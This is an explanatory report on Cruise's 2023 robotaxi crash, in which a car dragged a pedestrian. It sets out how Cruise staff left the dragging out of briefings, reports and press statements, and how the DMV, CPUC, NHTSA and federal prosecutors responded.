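The first global regulations for automated driving systems contain little about this problem. A United Nations forum adopted them in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The January 2026 draft required a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Cruise's pullover would fail that test, based on Exponent's findings.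 When a collision is unavoidable, the system must also aim to reduce its severity, but the draft set no measurable performance requirements, as the law firm Sidley noted in *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

In April 2026, Britain proposed guidance on how cars should respond to police and others who direct traffic. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the instructions a car might receive include both "stop after collision" and "move out of way". This leaves the choice to a person at the scene, who can look under the car, but it does not help in the first seconds after a crash, when nobody is there to give instructions.

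Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar problem in May 2025. A person on an electric scooter ran into one of its stopped, empty robotaxis in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi started to move, then stopped without touching the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a car stopped or moving at less than 0.5 meters per second (about 1 mph) could lose track of a person lying right next to it and drive off. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

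Zoox also had a separate system that detected impacts and alerted remote staff to look more closely. The company counted this as protection in higher-speed collisions, but in the May crash the robotaxi started to move anyway. An alert does not protect anyone if the car can move before a person responds. Carrier Management reported that Zoox's update improved its tracking of nearby pedestrians and prevented the car from moving when someone was close.

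## What did Cruise know, and what did it tell officials and the press?

By the morning of 3 October 2023, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 of its employees had learned that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise briefed officials four times that day, and its staff never raised the dragging themselves. They discussed it only with San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, who noticed it in a video and asked.

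Most of the evidence comes from the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise published. The company hired the law firm on 25 October, the day after the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, had suggested an outside review because "the word of Cruise employees won't be trusted", according to a message that Luu reproduced.

The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Some witnesses declined to talk or did not reply after Cruise laid them off, and the review was still going on when the report came out. Cruise and GM were both clients of the firm. The report's strongest evidence is therefore the messages it quotes from the time, many of which embarrass Cruise, and its weakest is Cruise staff's accounts of what officials saw.

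In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, also observed that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but wrote nothing about GM's. It credited GM with urging Cruise to mention the dragging in a later report to NHTSA, but gave no names or quotations. Readers therefore cannot tell when GM's managers learned of the dragging, or whether they could have pressed Cruise to disclose it sooner.

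### Who knew about the dragging, and when?

Remote assistance staff probably had the first clues. One operator saw the car pulling over, and another recalled seeing the woman on its hood and hearing the bumps. Koopman concluded that they seemed to know of the dragging almost immediately, which goes a little further than the evidence. That evidence is a colleague's notes from 10 and 12 October, which do not establish that either operator realized she was under the moving car. But Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise had asked the operators about it before then.

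A contractor at the scene had clearer evidence. He saw blood and skin on the street two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and took more than 100 photos and videos. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the images to the usual channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. He thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. The images were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. onward, but it kept no record of who looked at which images.

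Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, sent the first known message about the dragging at 3:45 a.m., in a Slack channel with 77 employees. He had looked at the remote assistance data and seen that the car stopped beside the Nissan, then drove on for one to two car lengths. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, Wood answered, "I believe so".

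By then the full video had existed for an hour and a half, but nobody at Cruise knew because the system didn't notify staff until 6:28 a.m., after it had processed all of the car's data. Cruise had six recordings of the crash, and much of the later dispute is about who saw which one.

| Recording | Ready at | What it shows | Outsiders who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 9:29 p.m. | The collision, with sound | None known |
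| 14 seconds | 9:32 p.m. | Both cars hitting her, but no pullover | Police |
| 21 seconds | 10:04 p.m. | A slowed version that stops as the Cruise car reaches her | Reporters |
| 4 seconds | 1:06 a.m. | Only the Nissan hitting her | None known |
| 12 seconds | 3:21 a.m. | The Nissan hitting her and her landing ahead of the Cruise car | Probably none |
| 45 seconds (the full video) | 2:14 a.m. | Both collisions, the pullover maneuver and the dragging | City agencies and NHTSA; the DMV disputes seeing all of it on 3 October |

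More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where staff discussed the dragging. During the meeting, Gil West told Kyle Vogt and five other leaders that the car had moved after the collision. Vogt replied by suggesting a simulation of a Cruise car in the Nissan's place, which he thought might be "quite powerful", according to Luu. Cruise later published a similar simulation. Senior leaders discussed the dragging again at 6:45 a.m., more than three hours before the first briefing.

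### Why did nobody take charge?

At 9:49 p.m., 20 minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team rated it "Sev-1", the label for minor collisions. Firefighters were already using heavy rescue tools to free the woman. At 11:31 p.m., Cruise raised the rating to "Sev-0", the label for major crashes with moderate to major injuries or a death. Only about 20 people were in the virtual "war room" for the worst crash in the company's history until Cruise changed the rating and paged up to 200 more.

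Cruise had a playbook for Sev-0 crashes. It assigned roles to an incident commander, the senior leaders and a crisis team, and set out phases from securing the scene to assessing what had gone wrong. At least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff "aborted" the playbook because it was "too manually intensive", and the firm thought other facts supported this.

The low rating delayed the wider response while the witnesses' memories were fresh. But Cruise corrected the rating more than ten hours before the first briefing, so it cannot explain the silence in the briefings. Abandoning the playbook probably did more harm. Nobody was clearly responsible for collecting what the contractors and remote assistance staff knew and passing it to everyone who would brief officials. Different employees attended each meeting, and several first learned of the dragging when they watched the video with officials.

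Senior staff were also preoccupied with the press. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, so Cruise had a fair complaint. At 11:50 p.m. David Estrada, the head of government affairs, described the footage Cruise then had as an "exonerating video". His deputy Prashanthi Raman answered that the company was "under siege". At a meeting just after midnight, according to attendees, Vogt chose which part of the footage reporters could see.

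### What did officials learn on 3 October?

In all four briefings, a Cruise employee described the crash, Wood played a video from his home computer, and the team waited for questions. Employees described this approach as letting the video speak for itself.

At 10:05 a.m., Wood and Raman played the full video twice for the mayor's transport adviser over a poor connection. According to Raman, the adviser noticed that the car moved again but did not ask about the dragging. Raman noticed the movement too. She said she had not known that the car dragged anyone, although Cruise's records list her as attending the 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed it. Wood knew about the dragging but did not mention it to the adviser.

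Before its 10:30 a.m. meeting with Cruise, NHTSA emailed the company the subjects it wanted to cover, including how the car moved "following impact" and whether its software or remote assistance could tell that a pedestrian was trapped. Because NHTSA had already asked about these subjects, waiting for questions was a poor excuse for Cruise's silence.

Cruise's team had also prepared to discuss the car's second movement. In a meeting at 9:05 a.m., Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, called it the "biggest issue candidly" and expected to have to explain it. Wood proposed the "minor collision" explanation, but the notes that Luu reproduced include advice that staff leave out the word "minor". The team decided to play the full video so that nobody could accuse Cruise of "hiding the ball".

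During the call, the video kept freezing or going blank. At least two attendees remembered that Wood paused it after the first impact to answer questions and never restarted it. NHTSA asked whether remote assistance could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and then whether the sensors could, and Wood answered yes both times. The second answer was misleading at best, because a camera had captured her legs but the software never recognized them.

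Someone then remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Attendees disagreed about whether Wood or an NHTSA official said it first. Quinn Emanuel thought the remark was probably about the rescue, when firefighters needed the car to stay still. But nobody from Cruise said that the car had already moved with her underneath. Afterwards, Andrew Rubenstein, a Cruise lawyer on the call, told a colleague that the video had cut out before the second movement. He expected NHTSA to have questions once it received the file, which Cruise uploaded at 1:40 p.m.

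Cruise briefed the DMV at 11:30 a.m. At 8:28 a.m., Estrada had emailed the department's director a summary of the crash that left out the dragging. He had missed the morning meetings, but he belonged to the Slack channel where Wood had posted the news. The team's talking points for the briefing also left out the dragging, although Wood and Fenrick had discussed it two hours earlier.

Bleich and Estrada sat with the director in Cruise's offices, while eight officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol joined remotely. Bleich said he watched the officials' reactions more than the video and left without knowing about the dragging. According to Wood and Raman, Wood said at most that the car had gone to a minimal risk condition. No one would have learned from this that a woman was under the car, and the remark does not appear in the meeting notes.

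**City agencies, 3:30 p.m.** The connection worked this time. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Wood replayed the full video as many as six times. When an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, Cruise's staff said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees on the call were also seeing the full video for the first time, and one described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning".

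### Did the DMV see the full video?

The DMV wrote in its suspension order that the footage it saw "ended with the AV's initial stop" and that Cruise had not disclosed any further movement. The DMV said it learned of the movement from another government agency. Several of Cruise's attendees maintained that Wood had played the full video to the end at least once. Others could not remember, and one agreed with the DMV.

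Cruise's security staff examined Wood's computer and found that he had the full video at the time of the briefing and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes. They did not establish which recording he played. Wood said his media player's history listed only the full video. Notes taken during the briefing record no connection problems, but Wood apologized to Raman for "the bandwidth issues" just after it ended.

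Quinn Emanuel concluded that Wood probably played the full video and that officials may well have been unable to see the end. This is the most plausible explanation, and it means both sides could have been honest. The DMV's description rules out the 4-second and 12-second clips, which ended before the Cruise car hit anyone, but fits a full video that froze partway, as it had for NHTSA an hour earlier. People who watched a clear version at the city briefing noticed the movement, which also supports this explanation. A whole group of officials would be unlikely to miss the dragging if they could see that part of the video, even if some looked away in shock, as Cruise staff recalled.

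On 10 October the DMV asked for footage from nine cameras, running from a minute before the impact until police asked remote assistance to disable the car. Three days later Cruise showed a nine-minute video from six cameras. It omitted the low front views that showed the pullover most clearly, and the DMV's staff were dissatisfied. One official asked, "where is the 9 camera view?" Cruise uploaded the full video that day. The official's question suggests that the DMV had seen nine-camera footage before, but that could have been the 12-second or 14-second recording, which also had nine views.

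The argument over the video is irrelevant, as Quinn Emanuel wrote. Cruise's staff knew that the picture had been poor, and any of them could have described the dragging in one sentence.

### What did the silence mean for the fleet?

When Vogt and West decided at 12:40 p.m. not to ground the fleet, Cruise had not told NHTSA or the DMV about the dragging. In the talking points for NHTSA, Cruise's team included an answer in case the agency asked whether the company had stopped its cars. The answer was that it had not, and that it had "not identified a fault" in the car's response. Cruise's engineers had not finished their analysis when the team wrote this, but the same team was calling the car's second movement its biggest issue, so the answer was too reassuring.

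Shortly after noon, the engineers showed Cruise's leaders a chart of the pullover maneuver. Nobody went back to NHTSA or the DMV to explain the maneuver. That evening, less than a day after the crash, Vogt and West closed the war room. Some employees suggested keeping a smaller crisis team, and Bleich supported the idea, but the company did not form one.

The secrecy therefore made the public less safe, apart from any damage to Cruise's reputation. The DMV could suspend Cruise's permits, but for ten days it did not have the recording that showed why it might need to. During that time, Cruise alone judged whether the risk of another dragging justified stopping its service.

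### What did Cruise tell the CPUC?

Jose Alvarado, a government affairs manager, phoned Kong, the CPUC analyst, at about 12:30 p.m. on 3 October. Kong swore that Alvarado told her the car had "immediately stopped" and contacted remote assistance, and that he did not mention the second movement or offer a video. Alvarado told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered to play Kong the full video and warned her that it was hard to watch, and that she had declined. He agreed that he had not mentioned the dragging, which was not in his talking points.

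Both accounts have some support. A week after the call, before the dispute began, Raman wrote in an internal document that Cruise had offered the video, but she had not been on the call and may only have been repeating what Alvarado told her. Kong's version of what Alvarado said about the car closely matches a line that Cruise was giving reporters on the day of the call. Without a recording, it is impossible to tell whether Alvarado offered the video.

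The CPUC formally requested information on 5 October and gave Cruise until 19 October. Cruise answered on the last day, as it usually did. It sent the full video, but its written account described only the pullover and not the dragging. Bezawit Dilgassa, the analyst who made the request, said in a sworn statement that Cruise had never contacted her on its own initiative to offer footage (*Declaration of Bezawit Dilgassa*, 2023).

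Cruise's public account was less accurate. The company wrote in its blog post of 24 October that it had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, "including the full video". Less than an hour before the post went up, Raman had asked Alvarado whether this was true of the CPUC. Alvarado replied, "No, we didn't share, but we did offer."

An administrative law judge and Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma, who had voted against Cruise's expansion in August, called the post misleading in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). They wrote that Cruise had withheld a full account for 15 days.

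### What did Cruise write in its reports to NHTSA?

NHTSA's Standing General Order required a first report within a day and updates after 10 and 30 days. According to the instructions, reports should cover "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise assigned the reports to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging.

He sent a draft to Fenrick, Rubenstein and a communications director at 11:30 a.m. on 3 October. The draft described the car's part in the crash only up to its "contact" with the pedestrian. Fenrick and the communications director approved it. Rubenstein passed on some edits, including a change from the Nissan "launching" the woman to "deflecting" her. Nobody proposed adding the dragging, although Fenrick had discussed it that morning and Rubenstein knew that NHTSA had not seen it on the call. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after sending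 the agency the full video.

Some employees later argued that the form covered only the collision. Quinn Emanuel rejected this argument because the instructions asked for post-crash details. The employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system, who was on vacation at the time, also rejected it. In late October Rubenstein drafted another defense for a staff meeting, but Cruise did not use it. He wrote that Cruise had shown NHTSA the full video before filing, which contradicted his own message of 3 October about the video cutting out.

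The ten-day report repeated the first one and stated that there were no updates, although *Forbes* had already reported the dragging. The paralegal had asked colleagues whether anything was new, "in particular" the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no medical news, but the paralegal took him to mean that nothing at all was new. A lawyer had to review the report only if the paralegal decided that something had changed.

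In early November, after GM intervened, Bleich told staff to include the dragging in the 30-day report. Rubenstein thought this unnecessary because Cruise was about to describe the dragging in its recall filing. In the final report, Cruise wrote that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward".

### Why did the press statement stay uncorrected?

Cruise's first press statement, posted at 12:53 a.m. on 3 October, described events only up to the collision. Staff also gave reporters an unattributed statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. As far as Quinn Emanuel could establish, the people who wrote these statements did not yet know that the car had moved again.

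Cruise's leaders knew this by their 6:45 a.m. meeting, where Vogt and Aaron McLear, the head of communications, discussed whether to correct the statement. The leaders left it unchanged. One participant said they feared that editing it would damage Cruise's credibility. Another employee wrote that they were leaning toward not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

The communications team kept giving reporters the "complete stop" statement into the afternoon, and several outlets published it. The team also kept showing reporters the 21-second video, which ended before the car pulled over. On 5 October, *Forbes* asked about a claim by Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise chose not to answer. The article ran the next day and appears to be the first public report of the dragging. Cruise did not remove the false statement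 from its talking points until 13 October, after a lawyer objected.

McLear defended the decision by saying that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Smith replied that Cruise had already shared something. A company may decline to comment, but Cruise was repeating a statement it knew to be false. Quinn Emanuel called Cruise's conduct toward the media "untrue and inappropriate" but made no finding about whether that conduct was intentional. The evidence supports Smith's conclusions that Cruise at some point began misleading the public intentionally, and that the firm had gathered compelling evidence of this but understated it in its conclusions.

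### Did Cruise intend to mislead regulators?

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise employees had tried to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. It argued mainly that hiding the dragging from the DMV would have made little sense, because Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day and showed it to the city, and the agencies were likely to talk to each other. According to an employee's account of a call on 12 October, an NHTSA official said that Cruise had been "quite upfront" about the crash. But the next day the same official complained that Cruise had not disclosed the car's second movement in the first meeting.

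This is good evidence that Cruise did not plan to hide the dragging from every official. But the city briefing is weaker evidence of openness than it looks, because the employees who argued for showing the city the full video had not seen it and did not know it showed the dragging.

The argument also does not excuse those who realized that regulators had missed the car's movement. At 12:13 p.m., just after the DMV briefing, Fenrick told Raman in a message reproduced by Luu that "no regulator has really clued in" to it. She called this a "bigger concern", so she may have been worried rather than pleased. But two hours later Cruise filed a report that left the movement out. Other employees recalled hearing that a colleague thought they were "lucky" the DMV had not asked. Quinn Emanuel accepted that there was some evidence of relief, but reasoned that being glad officials had missed something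 does not prove an earlier intent to deceive them. That is correct, but it leaves open whether some employees later chose not to correct the misunderstanding.

In November 2024 Cruise settled a criminal charge of providing a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors said the record, a report on the crash, had left out the second movement and the dragging. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* quotes them as saying that Cruise "admits and accepts responsibility". Cruise settled through a deferred prosecution agreement, so the evidence was not tested at trial, and a company may accept such a deal partly to avoid a trial. Courthouse News reported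 that officials cited Cruise's internal investigation and cooperation as reasons for a fairly light penalty.

The two outcomes conflict less than they seem to. Quinn Emanuel mainly asked whether employees had tried to deceive officials, relying on their messages and their own accounts of the briefings. The charge concerned a written report, and the intent it describes includes intent to "influence" an investigation. Someone could want a report to keep NHTSA's attention on the Nissan without planning to withhold the video. Still, Cruise's admission makes it hard to believe that the omission from the report was only an oversight.

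The California Public Utilities Commission did not have to decide whether Cruise meant to mislead it. The commission noted in its ruling that, under its rules, a company can mislead it by leaving out essential facts, even unintentionally.

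## What did regulators and prosecutors do, and on what legal grounds?

Three authorities fined Cruise a total of $2,112,500, each for leaving the dragging out of what it told officials, but no authority fined it for the dragging itself. The DMV imposed no fine, but it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, partly because of how the car had behaved.

| Authority | Date | Violation alleged | Fine | Other terms |
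|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMV | 24 October 2023 | Unsafe cars; misrepresented safety information | None | Suspension of both driverless permits |
| CPUC | 20 June 2024 | Withholding information from the commission for 15 days | $112,500 | Collision reports |
| NHTSA | 26 September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports | $1,500,000 | Corrective plan, regular reports and meetings for two years |
| Justice Department | 14 November 2024 | False record meant to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 | Compliance program and annual reports for three years |
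| Total | | | $2,112,500 | |

### The DMV's suspensions

The DMV issued two orders on 24 October 2023 because Cruise held separate permits for commercial service (the deployment permit) and for driverless testing. The car in the crash had been running under the deployment permit.

California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds for suspending that permit. The first comes from a rule that lets the DMV act when the performance of a company's cars shows they are unsafe for the public. For this ground, the DMV relied only on the pullover maneuver. It wrote that moving with the pedestrian underneath the car had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it, and that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely to such incidents.

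This wording is tentative for a finding that a whole fleet is unsafe. Although one human driver's mistake is weak evidence about other drivers, Cruise's driverless cars ran essentially the same software, so a design error in one was probably present in all of them. Cruise's recall soon confirmed this.

The second ground was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV treated the failure of Cruise's staff to disclose the pullover maneuver at the meeting of 3 October as misrepresentation, and argued that the omission hindered its ability to judge the cars' safety in time. This ground does not depend on the disputed video, because nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. It would have been weaker if officials had clearly seen the whole event on video and failed to ask about it.

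The DMV had a harder case against the driverless testing permit, since no test car had been involved in the crash. In its second order, the department reasoned that the crash raised concerns about the test cars too, and that running them was an unreasonable risk until it could determine whether they were safe (California DMV, 2023). It also invoked the safety exception to the usual 15 days' notice.

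By then the DMV had held the full video for 11 days, a long time to wait before declaring an emergency. But if the delay was a mistake, giving Cruise another 15 days would have made it worse.

The orders barred Cruise from commercial service and driverless testing until it showed the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies. Police could impound any car that broke the ban. Cruise had five days to request a hearing on the deployment permit and 60 days on the testing permit, but a request would not lift either suspension. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says that there was "no set time for a suspension" and that the department had given Cruise the steps for reinstatement.

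Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. This fits the DMV's reasoning, because a person in the car would probably have noticed the collision and kept the car still. But Cruise did not use the permit at first. According to General Motors' annual report for 2024, Cruise voluntarily paused all its driverless, supervised and manual operations in the United States in October 2023. The DMV could not have ordered a national halt, since its authority covers only California.

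Cruise returned to the road in April 2024 with a small fleet of human-driven cars in Phoenix. In June it still had no authority to carry passengers in its automated cars in California, Reuters reported. By November it was testing in Arizona with safety drivers and had announced plans for manual driving in Mountain View and Sunnyvale, according to Transport Topics. The DMV had ended Cruise's driverless service in California without revoking a permit, but reinstatement no longer had a purpose once GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December.

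### The CPUC's case

The DMV's action had automatically ended Cruise's authority to carry passengers in driverless cars, so the CPUC did not need to suspend the company. The commission's case concerned Cruise's honesty. It began on 1 December with the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023), an order to show cause, which requires a company to explain why the regulator should not punish it. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma and administrative law judge Robert Mason III set a hearing for 6 February 2024, at which Cruise's representatives would answer questions under oath.

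The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) accused Cruise of breaking its Rule 1.1, under which anyone doing business with the commission must never mislead it "by an artifice or false statement of fact or law". The rule covers unintentional omissions as well as deliberate lies, and the CPUC cited earlier decisions on intent, including a court case involving the utility Pacific Gas & Electric. This made the case fairly simple, because Jose Alvarado agreed that he had not mentioned the dragging to Ashlyn Kong.

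Shiroma and Mason also made a weaker accusation. The CPUC's 2020 decision required companies to send it every report that DMV regulations called for. They reasoned that because the DMV had found Cruise's disclosure incomplete, Cruise had also broken this requirement. But the DMV had objected to an omission in a meeting, not to a missing report. The regulation they quoted is a ground for suspending a testing permit, and the car was running under a deployment permit, which did not require crash reports to the DMV. Cruise settled, so the commission never had to defend this argument at a full hearing.

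The order also covered Cruise's misleading blog post of 24 October.

### How the CPUC arrived at $112,500

California law gave the commission several penalties to choose from for the 15 days in which Cruise had not given a full account, and the possible totals differed greatly.

| Section of the Public Utilities Code | Maximum per offense | Maximum for 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5411, fines for passenger carriers | $5,000 | $75,000 |
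| 5378(b), a civil penalty in place of suspending or revoking a carrier's permit | $7,500 | $112,500 |
| 2107, penalties for public utilities | $100,000 | $1,500,000 |

On 5 January 2024 Cruise offered to pay $75,000, the amount the first line would allow. It also offered to report more data on collisions and on what it called minimal risk conditions. These included any case where a car fully or partly blocked a traffic, bicycle or transit lane, or stopped within 200 feet of a rail line or crossing. San Francisco had been asking for data on stopped cars since well before the crash.

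Cruise asked the CPUC to postpone the hearing and settle the matter through mediation. Mason rejected mediation a week later, in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024). He wrote that mediation is for parties who disagree, and Cruise was the only party, so it would be "negotiating against and with itself". But he agreed to consider the settlement, postponed the hearing on the violations, and used the February date to question Cruise about its offer. Cruise had to submit the Quinn Emanuel report, bring someone who knew the investigation personally, and explain why it should not pay $112,500 or more. At the hearing, it raised its offer to $112,500.

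Kachwala and Shepardson reported that the CPUC described this sum as the maximum it could impose. That is true only under section 5378(b), and only if each day counts as one violation. The original order had also listed section 2107, which has a much higher limit. Cruise would have had a good argument against using that section, because it applies only where the law has "not otherwise" provided a penalty, and the law provides separate penalties for passenger carriers. But the calculation does not account for the blog post, which the CPUC had treated as a separate wrong.

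### San Francisco's objections

The city opposed the settlement in comments filed on 29 February. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2024) argued that the CPUC should not base the settlement solely on reports Cruise had commissioned. In its view, neither the Quinn Emanuel report nor the published version of the Exponent report, which Cruise had heavily redacted, gave an accurate or complete account. The city wanted the commission to gather more evidence and change the terms, or to hold the hearing it had originally planned. Mason had thought a hearing would not cost much or cause a long delay.

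San Francisco particularly objected to Quinn Emanuel's use of Cruise's briefing of the city as evidence that the company meant in good faith to disclose everything. The city had reason to object, since its officials learned of the dragging by asking about what they saw in the video. The objection mattered less to the penalty because Cruise had conceded that good faith was no defense under Rule 1.1.

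Cruise's settlement offer included more written reports, although misleading descriptions were the reason for the case. San Francisco argued that complete video and audio are usually the best evidence of what a driverless car did in a crash, and the best check on what its owner tells officials. It wanted the settlement to set standards for handing over recordings. The city also objected that the offer did not give the public access to the new data or require Cruise to acknowledge in the agreement what had happened.

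This criticism was sound. The CPUC waited 16 days for the full video, and a duty to supply it promptly would have addressed that delay. Sworn testimony might also have helped settle what Alvarado told Kong.

Cruise replied on 6 March, and the presiding officer then accepted the settlement, according to a staff report by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2024). The approval came on 20 June, according to *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash* (Chiem, 2024). Cruise agreed to report collisions in California to both the CPUC and NHTSA. SFist (2024) observed that the commission had declined to investigate independently and had relied on the report Cruise paid for. The reporting terms had little immediate effect because Cruise had no driverless cars in service in the state.

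### NHTSA's defect investigation

NHTSA handled the car's behavior and Cruise's reports as separate matters. On 16 October 2023, eight days before the DMV's suspensions, it opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, into whether Cruise's cars were "exercising appropriate caution around pedestrians". It had received two reports of Cruise cars in crashes with pedestrians, including the one of 2 October, and had found two public accounts of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

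Cruise identified 2,759 reports relevant to how its cars avoided pedestrians and behaved after collisions. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. NHTSA noted that the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian in all five collisions.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 14 January 2025 without answering its original question. It cited Cruise's November 2023 software recall and the company's later shutdown. But the recall only addressed what a car does after a collision, and would not, for example, have made a car approach a crosswalk more slowly. The finding that the cars took avoiding action does not answer the question either, because a car can brake hard after approaching too fast. The agency kept the right to act if new circumstances arose.

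NHTSA was also conducting an older investigation of Cruise, unrelated to the dragging, which it had opened in December 2022 after reports that the cars braked too hard or stopped without good reason. According to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*, the agency analyzed 7,632 reports of hard braking and found ten crashes, with four injuries. It closed the case in August 2024 after Cruise agreed to recall all 1,194 of its robotaxis for a software update.

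### The consent order

NHTSA fined Cruise over its crash reports. The agency had issued its Standing General Order under a federal law that lets it demand information from vehicle manufacturers. A company that breaks the order is liable for a civil penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. In the *Consent Order*, signed on 26 September 2024, NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed its one-day and ten-day reports and left it out of both. Cruise did not admit this in the order but agreed to pay $1.5 million.

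NHTSA acknowledged that it already had the full video when Cruise filed the first report, but the form required a written description. That requirement makes sense because officials should not have to watch a video to learn that a car dragged someone, and written descriptions are easier to compare across hundreds of crashes.

Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries, to add details about the automated driving system and the incidents. The number is small and comes from Cruise's own review, but the amendments show that the October reports were not the only ones with missing details. NHTSA told Cruise to submit a corrective action plan within 60 days, covering its procedures and training, and to ensure that future reports described the system's role in a crash objectively.

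Most of the order was about the future. Every 90 days, Cruise had to give NHTSA four kinds of information, with an additional first report on its operations after 60 days:

- **Operations:** the number of cars and the miles driven in each zip code, and whether the automated driving system was on and a safety driver was present.
- **Software:** a summary of each important update expected to affect how the cars drove.
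- **Traffic violations:** both official citations and violations that had been observed without one.
- **Safety measures:** the metrics and thresholds by which Cruise judged its cars, including benchmarks that would require it to reduce its operations.

The third item was useful because San Francisco police could not cite driverless cars for moving violations, so citations alone would have left out most of what the city complained about.

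The last item was the most ambitious. Cruise would have had to tell NHTSA in advance what results would make it cut back. NHTSA did not set a required level of safety, and Cruise would still have chosen its own benchmarks. Kyle Vogt and Gil West are not known to have used any such benchmark when they decided not to ground the fleet after the October crash.

NHTSA and Cruise were to meet every 90 days, and NHTSA could shorten the interval for both meetings and reports to 60 days. Cruise promised that GM representatives would attend, and GM committed to supporting the work. The order also bound Cruise's parent companies and successors, so a corporate reorganization would not end it.

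NHTSA soon had very little left to monitor. Cruise's corrective plan and first report on operations were due by 25 November 2024, and the other reports were due a month later. On 10 December, before Cruise had to send NHTSA its first set of safety benchmarks, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis.

The order's basic term ran until 26 September 2026. NHTSA could extend it by up to a year if it gave written notice and reasons at least 30 days before that date. It is unclear whether the agency extended the order or ended it early. An extension would have served little purpose because Cruise had no cars on the road.

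### The criminal charge

The Justice Department brought the only criminal case. On 14 November 2024 (Shepardson, 2024, *GM self-driving unit Cruise admits to submitting false report*), federal prosecutors in San Francisco charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA. They filed the case with a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they would not pursue the charge if Cruise met the terms.

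The criminal case and NHTSA's case both concerned Cruise's written account of the crash. NHTSA could fine Cruise for filing an incomplete report, whatever its reasons. The criminal charge, for which Cruise accepted responsibility, also required an intention to affect the investigation.

Prosecutors charged Cruise over its written report and did not accuse it of hiding the video. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California accepted that technical problems had kept the footage of the dragging from playing at the briefing.

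Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance program and report on it every year for three years. If it breaks the agreement in that time, prosecutors can go ahead with the charge.

Prosecutors gave several reasons for settling on these terms. Cruise had carried out a thorough internal investigation and published the findings. It had pointed out facts that would interest the government, shared some legally privileged documents and made witnesses available. It had also improved its operations, and the employees it identified as responsible no longer worked there.

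Some of Cruise's cooperation deserved credit. Companies rarely have to publish an investigation that embarrasses them, and much of what the public knows about Cruise's conduct comes from the Quinn Emanuel report. But Cruise offered to cooperate only after learning that the government had opened an investigation, so it had not turned itself in. Prosecutors also gave it credit for the Quinn Emanuel investigation, which Cruise had paid for and San Francisco had called inadequate. That investigation influenced the outcome with both the CPUC and the Justice Department, and no authority published a comparably detailed account of its own.

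Prosecutors charged the company, though Cory LeGars, an investigator at the Transportation Department's inspector general's office, said the agreement held "Cruise, LLC and its employees accountable". The consequence prosecutors mentioned for employees was the loss of their jobs.

The agreement's term runs until November 2027, and it appears to still be in force. It requires less of Cruise in practice now that the company has shrunk and runs no cars, which leaves little for a safety compliance program to cover.

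### The SEC inquiry

In January 2024, Cruise disclosed that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, was also investigating it, according to Fortune (2024). The inquiry was still open that August, when Verdict reported on the hard-braking recall.

The SEC's inquiry has had no publicly known result. GM did not list it among the significant legal proceedings in its annual reports for 2024 and 2025. This is weak evidence that the inquiry is over, because GM names only the matters in which it thinks a significant loss is reasonably possible. The SEC can also drop an inquiry without announcing it.

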